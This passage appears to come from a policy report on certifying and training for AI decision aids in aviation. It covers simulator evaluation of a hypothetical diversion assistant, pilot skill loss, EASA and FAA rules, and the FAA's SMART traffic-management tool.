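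The FAA does not accept analysis alone for new ways of managing displayed information. To see how pilots make decisions, the manufacturer needs a simulator, where it can reproduce the storm, the radio calls and the dwindling fuel supply. Flight tests are the most realistic but give evaluators the least control, since evaluators cannot create a thunderstorm and should not let a crew run low on fuel. Flight tests are better for confirming that pilots can read the display in sunlight and turbulence.

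The FAA also distinguishes evaluations from tests. The manufacturer can run an evaluation on equipment that approximates the final design, generally without an FAA official present. A test requires equipment that conforms to the final design, and an official attends. For learned AI, the conforming equipment should include the exact trained version that will go into service, since retraining could change the rankings that pilots saw during the test.

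### Pilots and scenarios

The participants should resemble the pilots who will use the assistant. The manufacturer's own test pilots are good at finding faults early, but they may know the system too well to show how an airline crew would use it. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2025 report that defines categories of pilot and gives a method for choosing representative pilots. A manufacturer might recruit 24 pilots from several airlines and form 12 crews, each with a captain and a first officer. They would get only the training that airlines plan to provide.

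Scenarios should cover normal flights, failures and crew errors. GAMA has also published a method for predicting errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which deals with both omissions and wrong actions. A manufacturer could use it to decide which mistakes to include. A plausible set for the assistant would be:

| Scenario | Main measure | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Both planned airports close and the ranking is sound | Time to a decision; workload rating | All crews choose a suitable airport, on average no more slowly than without the assistant |
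| The chosen airport closes after the pilots accept it | Time until they notice | All crews notice while they can still reach another airport with reserve fuel |
| One pilot, on the evaluator's secret instructions, enters too much fuel | Whether the other pilot or the system catches it | All crews correct the figure before committing to an airport |
| The assistant stops working while the crew is handling an electrical fault | Time to resume the search by hand | All crews find a suitable airport without neglecting the fault |
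| The first-ranked airport has a runway that is too short when wet, and no alert appears | Whether the crew rejects it | All crews reject it before starting an approach |

The experiments on complacency and automation bias and the gaps in Boeing's tests of MCAS suggest how to run these scenarios. Evaluators should give the pilots other work to do, reproduce in the simulator every alert that would accompany a failure, and report missed errors separately from average performance. They should also run some diversions without the assistant for comparison.

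The crews must not know that a bad ranking is coming. Once a crew has caught one, it will look for another, so only the first bad ranking each crew sees shows how unsuspecting pilots behave. If the manufacturer tests three kinds of bad ranking on 12 crews, it has only four unsuspecting crews for each kind.

Even 12 crews cannot establish how often pilots would miss an error. If all 12 rejected the short runway, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 12 attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the manufacturer would need about 60 crews with no failures. The FAA considers it infeasible to set criteria for error frequency in these evaluations, and says that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of errors. A criterion that "all crews" succeed is therefore best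 used to trigger an investigation if any crew fails, because success by every crew does not prove that failures are rare.

### Resolving the findings

Suppose five of the 12 crews accept the short runway. According to the FAA, errors in an evaluation may mean that the design, procedures or training should change, that the scenario was unrealistically difficult, or that the pilots had too little training beforehand. The evaluators would interview the crews and review the recordings to decide which explanation fits. They might find that the pilots read the runway length but did not work out how much more runway they needed on a wet surface.

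The manufacturer could add a reminder to verify the ranking, but a similar reminder made no difference in Skitka's experiment. It could also require several confirmations, although the FAA warns that pilots may find ways around protections that become a nuisance. Showing the required landing distance beside the runway length would be better. Better still, a conventional calculation could remove any airport whose runway is too short before the assistant ranks the rest, so that the pilots would no longer be the only protection against this error.

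After the change, the manufacturer should repeat the scenario with new crews, since the original ones know what to look for. If pilots still miss serious errors, the safety assessment can no longer assume that pilots will catch them. The failure would then move to a more severe class, and the software might need a more stringent design assurance level.

Most of this procedure would be the same if the assistant used a programmed ranking instead of AI. The manufacturer would still state the function, list the tasks, recruit the pilots, measure their performance and correct the display. Learned AI requires some extra care in judging complexity and keeping track of the trained version, but choosing the scenarios is the harder problem.

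### Choosing scenarios for errors nobody has listed

The ranking is learned, so it has no programmed rules for an evaluator to read. With such rules, an evaluator could notice, for example, that they ignored wet runways and write a scenario about it. The short runway was in the table only because someone happened to think of it. The assistant, like the airport recogniser, could do well in every scenario and still fail in conditions that nobody tried.

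As a partial solution, the manufacturer could search for errors before involving pilots. It could run the assistant through many thousands of recorded and simulated diversions and compare its rankings with conventional calculations and the judgement of experienced flight planners. The worst disagreements would become simulator scenarios. This would find more errors than a meeting of experts could, but only in the situations the simulation generates, and only if the comparison identifies them as errors.

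Evaluators can also test whether pilots catch a bad choice by planting errors in the assistant's rankings. They don't need to know how the assistant would make such errors, because pilots see only the ranking and the information around it. The planted errors could range from a closed airport to one that the aircraft would reach with slightly too little fuel. The results would show how obvious an error has to be before crews reliably notice it, and therefore which errors the engineers have to prevent by other means.

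Planted errors show only how pilots respond to mistakes that evaluators imagine, while the assistant's real mistakes may occur in unusual weather, when the pilots are busiest and the evidence is hardest to interpret. The existing procedure can therefore measure how well crews cope with a given error, but engineers must identify which errors are likely. Whether that justifies extra requirements depends on how much the assistant's safety relies on the crew catching its errors.

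### How researchers have evaluated cockpit prototypes

The real counterpart of the assistant is COMBI, a prototype from HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI in aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes how it uses machine learning to find up to three airports in less than a minute, a search that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. Pilots can ask why it chose them. The comparison probably exaggerates the time saved, because it leaves out the time pilots need to read, check and agree on the result. It also doesn't show whether they would notice a poor recommendation.

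HAIKU's other cockpit prototype, FOCUS, helps a single pilot who has been startled by a sudden event. It measures signs such as heart rate and breathing, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. Researchers ran two simulations of a lightning strike with airline pilots and reported that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of emergency. The design's main risk is that FOCUS highlights the wrong instrument and a startled pilot follows it. Researchers could test this by having FOCUS make that error in a simulation.

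The project also compiled 165 human factors requirements for AI systems, of which 51 overlap with EASA's AI guidance. They cover eight areas:

- human-centred design
- roles and responsibilities
- sense-making, which includes understanding the situation and the AI's explanations
- communication
- teamworking
- managing errors and failures
- competencies and training
- organisational readiness, such as staffing and acceptance by users

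The requirements are written as questions for a review team. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) describe a team of a human factors specialist, the designer, an AI developer and at least one operator who has tried the prototype. The team decides whether the design meets each requirement, needs to change, or cannot be judged yet. It also draws a step-by-step diagram of what the person and the AI do, and looks for ways the sequence could go wrong. Each analysis typically takes one to five days.

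The FOCUS team raised 27 issues when it went through the requirements. Some of the resulting changes and proposals dealt with whether pilots could tell if the support was on, how it might interfere with other alerts and how to measure workload. These are ordinary human factors questions, and 25.1302 already covers much of this. Other questions, such as whether to adapt the AI to individual pilots, were less familiar. The team also proposed a structured search for possible failures, which suggests that the earlier simulation had not been designed around one.

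The design teams found the reviews useful, but they had taken part in the process they were judging. Many of the questions about training and organisations could not be answered because FOCUS was at such an early stage. Researchers could test whether the AI requirements add anything by having one team review a prototype against 25.1302 and another review it against all 165 requirements, then comparing the problems they find. Without such a comparison, the 27 issues show that a careful review is worthwhile, but not that the review had to be specific to AI.

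The HAIKU paper also acknowledges that hazard analysts lack a model of when particular kinds of AI will fail, and know little about how people and AI will fail together. It suggests simulations lasting months to show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. This would suit an assistant that pilots use on every flight. But diversions are rare, so a pilot might use a diversion assistant only a few times in a career. That would leave little opportunity to become complacent through use, or to learn from experience in which situations its ranking is wrong.

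## How does training for automation carry over to AI?

If pilots will use a diversion assistant only a few times in a career, they have to learn most of what they know about it in training. Airlines already teach pilots to use automation, check it and take over from it. Much of this training would suit an AI system without changes, but it works best for faults that someone can describe in advance.

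### Setting the training for a new system

To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft. In the United States, a board of FAA specialists evaluates each new type or variant and sets the minimum training. It grades the differences between variants from A to E. Pilots can learn a level A difference by reading about it, while a level E difference requires training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. In Europe, the manufacturer proposes a minimum syllabus for EASA to approve.

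A board that sets pilot training for a new aircraft model can require training only for the differences it knows about. The FAA originally let 737 pilots move to the MAX after a computer-based course, but the officials who made that decision did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight. In November 2020, after the two crashes, the agency required simulator training.

A regulator might require a short computer course on the diversion assistant's display and a simulator session on using it. Deciding what pilots could stop learning would be harder. The FAA acknowledges that no method exists for determining which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need once automation takes over a task. Until one exists, airlines would be wise to keep teaching pilots to choose an airport by themselves.

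### What the FAA asks airlines to teach

The basic principle of the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is that every pilot should know where the aircraft is going and be fully able to fly it by hand, whatever automation is on. The document is an active advisory circular, so airlines may comply with the training rules in other ways.

Pilots should learn to read the mode labels, explain what each mode does and predict what it will do next. They should practise complete and partial failures, including faulty sensors and problems that have no checklist. They should also practise taking over from automation, when they expect to and when they do not.

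The FAA also wants pilots to make "reasonableness checks" by comparing a system's inputs and outputs with a rule of thumb. If a figure looks wrong and time is short, they can fall back on a simpler, more conservative choice. These checks matter because automation is usually right, which makes its errors easy to miss. The agency cites an industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of the errors made in entering data or using the systems.

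To keep up manual flying skills, airlines should encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, with different combinations of automation switched off. The captain decides when this is sensible, given the weather, traffic and crew. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA also wants simulator training to go beyond familiar exercises. For example, a pilot might fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from a controller.

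Crew resource management is training in how a crew communicates, shares tasks and makes decisions. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000) says it depends on pilots understanding each task the same way, which they get from standard procedures. One pilot flies while the other monitors. If the aircraft strays from its path, the monitoring pilot says so, then suggests a correction, then takes control if necessary. Some airlines require the monitoring pilot to take over after two challenges without a response.

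Pilots could use the same method when a colleague proposes the assistant's first choice of airport. But if both have read the same ranking, the second pilot is not an independent check. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than people working alone. An airline could have one pilot look up the runway, weather and fuel before seeing the ranking. The same precaution would be needed with a programmed adviser.

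### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. They separated hand-flying (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from the thinking that manual flight requires. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

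The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. With both systems off, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They controlled speed less reliably, especially when they had to abandon a landing.

The pilots' thinking skills were much weaker. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging the point where a crew must abandon the approach if it cannot see the runway.

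The researchers also introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings for them. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 triggered the stall warning, and half the group triggered it at least four times. Seven pilots said their airline's regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

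Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which fits the idea that thinking skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation is doing. But the study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown with less automation. It is therefore better evidence of which skills are weak than of how much skill pilots have lost, or why.

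The distinction matters for AI because systems like the diversion assistant take over thinking rather than hand-flying. An airline that responds to AI only by scheduling more manual flying could be maintaining the wrong skill. Pilots would also need to practise diversions without the assistant.

### Evidence from people who use AI

Recent studies of skill loss with AI come mainly from medicine, education and programming. Several concern colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video as a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

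This may not be a loss of skill. The doctors saw different patients in the two periods, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the patients differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They compared the doctors' odds of finding at least one growth of 5 mm or more before they had AI and after they lost it. Lower odds after losing AI would suggest a loss of skill.

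| Doctors | Odds ratio, after AI compared with before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 1.03 | 0.79 to 1.34 |
| Experienced (6) | 0.93 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

These results are evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill, but the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate one. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but the improvement did not last after they lost access to the AI.

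People who are still learning may be at greater risk. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they used the AI passively.

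*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern in logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, but their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. Those who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with, so the help did not necessarily cause the decline.

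Not all older tools cause skill loss. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. The effect probably depends on whether people keep doing the thinking they will need later. For instance, a trainee pilot could choose an airport and explain the choice before seeing the AI assistant's ranking. A programmed assistant that produced the same ranking would take away the same practice, so skill loss alone is not a reason to treat AI separately.

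### What transfers and what may need adding

Pilots using the neural autothrottle would need the same training as pilots using any other autothrottle. They would learn its modes, when not to use it, what to do if it disconnects and how to take over. Pilots would learn not to use the diversion assistant after an engine fire, and would practise searching for a diversion airport by hand in case its screen went blank.

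Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, argue that AI requires a more thorough redesign of training. They want pilots to learn when an AI system's advice is reliable, say aloud when it doesn't match what they expect, and have a structured way to challenge it. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not test them, and part of their argument applies only to AI that keeps learning in service. For each proposed addition to training, it helps to ask whether pilots of programmed systems need it too.

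Pilots need to recognise conditions outside a system's tested range. The FAA already asks airlines to teach pilots when not to engage automation. A crosswind limit is easy to teach because the pilot can read the wind speed. If the manufacturer of the airport recogniser knows that it is unreliable over snow, "do not use over snow" is the same kind of limit. But the boundary of the tested range may be some combination of light, angle and background that no pilot could recognise. The system then has to detect that it is outside its range, as EASA's *Concept Paper* proposes, and pilots need to practise responding to the alert.

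Judging advice whose errors follow no simple rule is a problem more distinctive to AI. Programmed systems also have traps, which pilots call "gotchas". ACT ARC (2019), a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, uses the word for system behaviour and circumstances known to lead to flight path errors. Instructors can teach these one by one because they recur in recognisable situations. An airline could compile a list of such traps for the diversion assistant from testing and service reports, but it could not assume that the next error would resemble those on the list.

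Reasonableness checks are more useful here, because a pilot can see that a runway is too short without knowing why the assistant got it wrong. They work best on large errors in facts that pilots can look up. They are much less help if all three airports are suitable but the assistant has ranked them badly. A bad ranking would usually cost the airline money without endangering anyone, so training should concentrate on the facts that decide whether a landing is safe.

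Practice with realistic wrong outputs is also useful for both automation and AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical experiment, shows one way to make the errors believable. It gave each participant 12 recommendations from a simulated AI system and placed the three wrong ones in borderline cases. An airline could do the same with errors engineers found while testing the assistant. But if a quarter of the advice in training is wrong, pilots may learn to distrust a system that is nearly always right. Instructors should mix a few varied errors into many sound rankings and tell pilots afterwards how often the real system fails.

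Ziakkas and colleagues would also include scenarios with no clear right answer. These could make for good discussions, but instructors would need other scenarios to measure whether pilots are getting better at catching errors.

Pilots already retrain after updates to ordinary software. With a programmed system, the manufacturer can usually tell them which rules it has changed, but retraining a neural network can change its output in situations that nobody meant to affect. The manufacturer should run the old and new versions on the same set of diversions and look for differences that pilots would notice. If the display and the necessary checks stay the same, a short bulletin may be enough. But pilots need new training if, for example, they had learned to distrust the old version over mountains and the new one is weaker near coasts. Updates are probably the strongest case for an AI-specific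 addition to training practice, although most of the extra work falls on the manufacturer.

Airlines can use operational data to decide what to train. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, suggest tracking how often people override an AI system. A falling rate could mean that pilots have become complacent or that the advice has improved, so an airline would have to review the advice as well as the pilots' responses. Diversions might also be too rare to show a trend.

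### What Europe requires and proposes

In its *Concept Paper*, EASA proposes that manufacturers identify any new competencies people need to use an AI system and address gaps in those people's training. Manufacturers would also assess the risk of skill loss and reduce it through training. Organisations that use AI would adapt their courses and ensure that licences and certificates take account of AI. EASA also wants instructors, examiners, inspectors and senior managers to receive awareness training on subjects including basic AI concepts, human factors and ethics.

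It also proposes "human-AI resource management", analogous to crew resource management. The corresponding objective applies to designers, who should reduce errors caused by unclear task sharing, poor communication and incomplete cross-checks. If an AI system replaces one of two people, the new procedures should be at least as effective as those the two people followed.

The paper's objectives are not binding. EASA describes them as a first set, not definitive guidance, and in November 2025 it began consulting on a formal regulatory proposal for AI. General awareness training would help an inspector who has never dealt with machine learning, but an hour on the known errors of the system in their own cockpit would probably help pilots more.

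In February 2025 the EU's AI Act, which covers all industries, began requiring organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", but it set no syllabus for pilots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage such training, so an airline would need to check which version is in force. Under the Act, the Commission must also take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Any detailed requirements for pilots would therefore be more likely to come through aviation law.

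### What training cannot fix

Instructors cannot teach a failure that nobody has identified, whether in the airport recogniser or in a programmed system. The FAA accepts that airlines cannot train pilots for every malfunction and should not expect them to act as test pilots. General skills still help, because a pilot who suspects the recogniser can check the aircraft's satellite position without knowing what went wrong. But the pilot may have no reason to check if the wrong airport looks plausible and no other instrument shows a discrepancy.

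Training also does little to improve how well people monitor a system that almost never fails. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. The researchers recommended more active monitoring but questioned whether people can get better at it. Skitka's training experiment also suggests that training helps little.

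A manufacturer should therefore not count on a training course to make pilots catch rare errors unless it has tested pilots after the course without telling them to expect an error. If they miss too many, a longer course probably won't be enough. Filtering short runways out of the diversion assistant's list would protect every flight, even if the pilots forget their training.

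## Does the same approach work in air traffic control?

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA reported that European air traffic control has no equivalent of the cockpit design rule 25.1302. The main EU regulation for air traffic services, Regulation 2017/373, requires a safety assessment of the equipment, procedures and people involved whenever a provider changes its systems. It also covers controllers' fatigue, stress and working hours, but it does not require any human factors work in the design of equipment. EASA concluded that no existing requirement covered the whole field, so it had none to which it could add human factors requirements for AI.

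A safety assessment may miss problems that a human factors assessment would find. Suppose a provider buys a hypothetical AI adviser that predicts which aircraft will come closer than the minimum distance controllers must keep between them, and recommends a turn for one of them. The safety assessment would examine how a wrong recommendation could lead to a collision and whether the controller would catch it. It might not cover whether the recommendations arrive too late to be useful, or whether a controller who accepts them all day still has a clear picture of the traffic. A careful assessor would check both anyway, because a controller without that picture may not catch a wrong recommendation, but the regulation leaves this to the assessor.

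The gap matters most for the simplest AI. EASA would add no human factors guidance at Level 1A, where AI is not supposed to change the operator's work, because existing requirements for interface design should be enough. One of its examples is a tool that uses AI to analyse an aircraft's climb and check whether it will pass too close to other aircraft. The controller would use it like a conventional tool, so treating it as ordinary automation seems right. But the existing requirement EASA cites at this level is the cockpit rule, which does not apply to a controller's screen. Relying on existing requirements therefore leaves this tool with no specific human factors requirement for its design.

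The UK Civil Aviation Authority reads the regulation differently. *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), its review for the EU-funded SafeTeam project, lists human factors integration and usability among the subjects that Regulation 2017/373 covers. EASA's account is more convincing on equipment design because it identifies which provisions deal with people and explains why they fall short. Under both readings, the air traffic service provider is responsible for showing that a new tool is safe.

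### What has changed since 2024

In 2023, the EU adopted new rules for approving air traffic equipment and the organisations that make it, so EASA already knew about them when it reported the gap. EASA thought the rules made AI at Levels 1 and 2 possible. Its first list of supporting material to adapt for AI mostly concerned software assurance, safety assessment and monitoring after a change. The list also included technician training, but not the design of controllers' displays.

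In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these include human factors guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. An EASA rulemaking document lists the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment among those involved. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular areas in September 2026.

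These proposals could fill the gap for AI but leave it open for other equipment. A provider that bought a conflict adviser built with machine learning would have to meet human factors requirements that did not apply to a programmed adviser with the same display, even though mode confusion and complacency would be just as likely with both. It would make more sense to write a general human factors requirement for controllers' equipment, like the one for cockpits, and add AI requirements only where the technology creates a different problem.

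### Methods that fill the gap

Until requirements exist, EASA refers providers to two existing methods. One is the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the EU's research programme for modernising air traffic management. The other is EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case. In both, a project team works out how a change will affect people's jobs, decides what to do about each problem, and collects evidence that the solution works. Neither method depends on how the software was developed, so a team could use either for the AI conflict adviser.

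SafeTeam also points to two guidance documents from the UK Civil Aviation Authority for evaluating controllers' workload and trust, designing interfaces and preventing over-reliance. European providers therefore have plenty of practice to draw on, though the law does not require them to use it.

In the United States, the FAA buys and operates most of the equipment its controllers use. It can write human factors requirements into a contract, but it then checks for itself whether the equipment meets them, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a separate regulator. Buyers often use a technology readiness scale to judge how close a system is to working, but a system can score well even if the people who need it cannot use it safely.

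A 2021 US standard defines nine human readiness levels meant to correct this. *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*, by Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how the FAA could use them in its purchasing. The table applies the levels to the invented conflict adviser.

| Level | What the standard expects | What this could mean for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles, then guidelines, then requirements for human performance | The team decides what controllers must check and how much time they need |
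| 4–5 | Tests of parts of the task, then of prototypes | Controllers try the display with recorded traffic |
| 6 | A mature design, informed by realistic simulation | Controllers work full sectors in a simulator, with radio calls, shift handovers and some wrong advice |
| 7 | Tests of the design in the operational environment with representative users | Controllers from several centres test it in a control room |
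| 8 | Approval of the complete system, including its users, in real operations | The provider approves the trained version that controllers will use |
| 9 | Successful use with systematic monitoring | The provider tracks missed conflicts, bad advice and how controllers respond |

The scale is useful mainly for exposing work that nobody has done. It does not specify how to collect the evidence, and it relies on human factors experts to choose which questions apply. In all 14 case studies that Austrian and colleagues found, researchers took a past project, such as a missile programme or a drone control station, and asked how the scale might have helped. This is weak evidence, because it is easier to see what a project needed once its outcome is known. Austrian and colleagues found no organisation that had used the scale from the start of a large purchase.

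Retraining also makes the scale harder to apply. If the provider retrains the adviser on a new year of traffic, the evidence for level 8 applies to a version that controllers no longer use. The provider would have to decide which tests to repeat, much as an aircraft manufacturer would for a retrained diversion assistant.

A controller's tool is easier to evaluate in one respect, because a controller might see dozens of recommendations in a shift, whereas pilots rarely divert. Engineers can run the tool in shadow mode, where it processes live traffic but nobody acts on its output, and compare its recommendations with what controllers did. This could reveal many errors before anyone relies on the tool. It would not show whether controllers become complacent after months of good advice, so the provider would need to measure that separately.

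### Guidance for controllers' decision support tools

The FAA was studying imperfect advice to air traffic staff well before the current interest in AI. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports an experiment on how people use tools for managing traffic flow, starting from the fact that such tools are typically not completely accurate. *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019) gives guidelines for designing these tools and training people to use them. The United States therefore had existing practice for controllers' tools, in the form of guidance.

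The FAA nevertheless paid for separate guidance on AI. In December 2022, its human factors division began a $913,453 project with Ohio State University. According to the FAA's project record, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, the researchers would first identify likely uses of AI in air traffic control, then write practical advice on roles and responsibilities, interfaces, and methods of design and evaluation.

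The result was Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Nadine Sarter, a leading researcher on mode confusion, is one of its seven authors. The guidance covers safety-critical work by controllers, by traffic managers, who balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and sectors, and by the technicians who maintain the equipment. It concentrates on decision support tools that do three things:

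- generate alerts, such as a warning that two aircraft are on course to pass too close
- help diagnose faults, for instance in a radar that has started to lose aircraft
- recommend plans for resolving a conflict

Programmed tools can perform all three functions, so the intended readers are a more likely reason for giving AI its own guidance. Smith and colleagues wrote for AI developers, systems engineers and programme managers as well as human factors specialists, and the project aimed partly to raise awareness. An AI developer who has never worked in a control room may not know about automation bias, even though the research is decades old. Guidance for such readers can be worthwhile even if most of it applies equally to programmed tools.

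The project is in some tension with the FAA's roadmap, which by default treats these problems as automation issues. The two are compatible if AI guidance adds to the 2019 handbook instead of replacing it. A team buying the conflict adviser could use the handbook for the adviser's display and for controller training. It would need extra guidance on questions such as how to tell controllers that traffic is unlike anything in the training data, or what to tell them when a new version behaves differently.

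### How controllers respond to advice

Training an adviser to solve problems as controllers do may not be enough to make it acceptable to them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this by giving controllers recommendations that were actually replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions, and the controllers sometimes rejected them.

Controllers may reject good advice because they have more than one good way to resolve a conflict and may not choose the same one twice. They may also judge a solution more harshly when they believe it came from a machine. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of an adviser's quality. The same problem complicates training on controllers' past decisions, which may not match what they would want next time.

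The European MAHALO project studied transparency and conformance (how closely the system's solutions match the controller's own). *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* draws on experiments, controllers' feedback and workshops to advise on AI design, personalisation, transparency and the interface.

Personalisation is probably the most distinctive of these subjects. Designers can give a programmed tool adjustable settings, but a learned tool can imitate an individual controller from examples. That might make its advice easier to accept, but it would also make the tool less useful as a second opinion, because it could copy the controller's bad habits. Controllers hand over their sectors at the end of a shift, so a colleague might inherit a plan in someone else's style. If each controller's version behaves differently, the provider also has more versions to test.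 These are reasons to personalise how a tool presents information before personalising what it recommends.

Explaining the advice also has limits. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) describes two earlier experiments that compared three levels of information. The first showed people the system's goals and proposed actions, the second added its reasoning, and the third also added the likely outcome and how uncertain it was. More information did not necessarily produce better results. A controller with a minute to separate two aircraft may benefit more from seeing clearly where each will go than from an explanation of how the software chose a turn.

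The same paper reports a workshop with 20 people who were developing AI assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. One of their main questions was how to make operators trust the system. The workshop lasted 25 minutes and covered developers' concerns, so it is not evidence of how controllers behave.

SafeTeam provides a practical example. Its project developed an assistant that forecasts how complex the traffic in a sector will become, so that staff can prepare. The project planned to compare controllers' workload, awareness of the traffic and safety indicators with and without it. The UK regulator found several weaknesses in the design:

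- The assistant gave no indication of how uncertain its forecasts were.
- Nobody would be alerted if the forecasts became less accurate as traffic changed.
- The assistant did not allow for different procedures in different regions, such as London and Scotland, or for how experienced a controller was.
- It was unclear how the developer, the service provider and the controller would share responsibility for an incident. At present, the responsibility falls on the controller who makes the decision.

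The regulator also worried that busy controllers would rely too much on the assistant. It suggested looking at the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their own workload. This would be useful for measuring workload but could be misleading about over-reliance, because controllers who stop checking forecasts have less to do and might report a lower workload. Planted errors, like those in the diversion assistant's rankings, would be a better test of over-reliance.

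The UK regulator found no dedicated approval route for an assistant that only gives advice at the planning stage. It warned that this could delay a useful tool unless the provider makes a clear case based on risk. The lack of a suitable process can also lead to a poor tool being approved.

### SMART and other tools in use

The largest current example is SMART, an AI tool for managing traffic across the United States. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for SMART and a related data system. The agency launched SMART around Washington on 21 September. On 10 November, it announced that it would use the tool at all 22 of its en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

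SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. It then recommends changes to routes and schedules. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review these recommendations and send them to the agency's command centre in Virginia, which passes them on to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

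Under this arrangement, bad advice is unlikely to cause an immediate collision, but it could still make a controller's job harder. If SMART's staffing data were out of date, for example, it might recommend sending extra flights through a sector that was short of controllers. The controllers there would then have to handle traffic on a route that other people had approved.

Having several people review each recommendation should help, but only if they check different things, since working in pairs did not help Skitka's students. A local manager may be reluctant to question a recommendation that two other offices have already approved. The manager's review is most valuable when it draws on local facts that SMART lacks, such as that a radio is faulty or a trainee is working a busy sector.

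The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and the November announcement, saving an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day. The averages cover only the time and fuel saved on rerouted flights, so they do not show whether other flights were delayed, how often staff rejected the advice, or whether controllers' workload changed.

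According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. The tool's main users are traffic managers, but controllers handle the resulting traffic. Any of the human factors methods above would involve both groups. The retrospective studies of human readiness suggest involving them early, but the FAA launched the tool only three months after awarding the contract.

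More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART until it answered their questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART had to meet before the FAA used it nationwide. If the 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days. Ryan reports that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, so the announcement gives no basis for placing SMART on the human readiness scale.

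*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had relieved some of his worries. Published test results, unlike a private conversation, would let controllers and outside specialists judge the tool for themselves.

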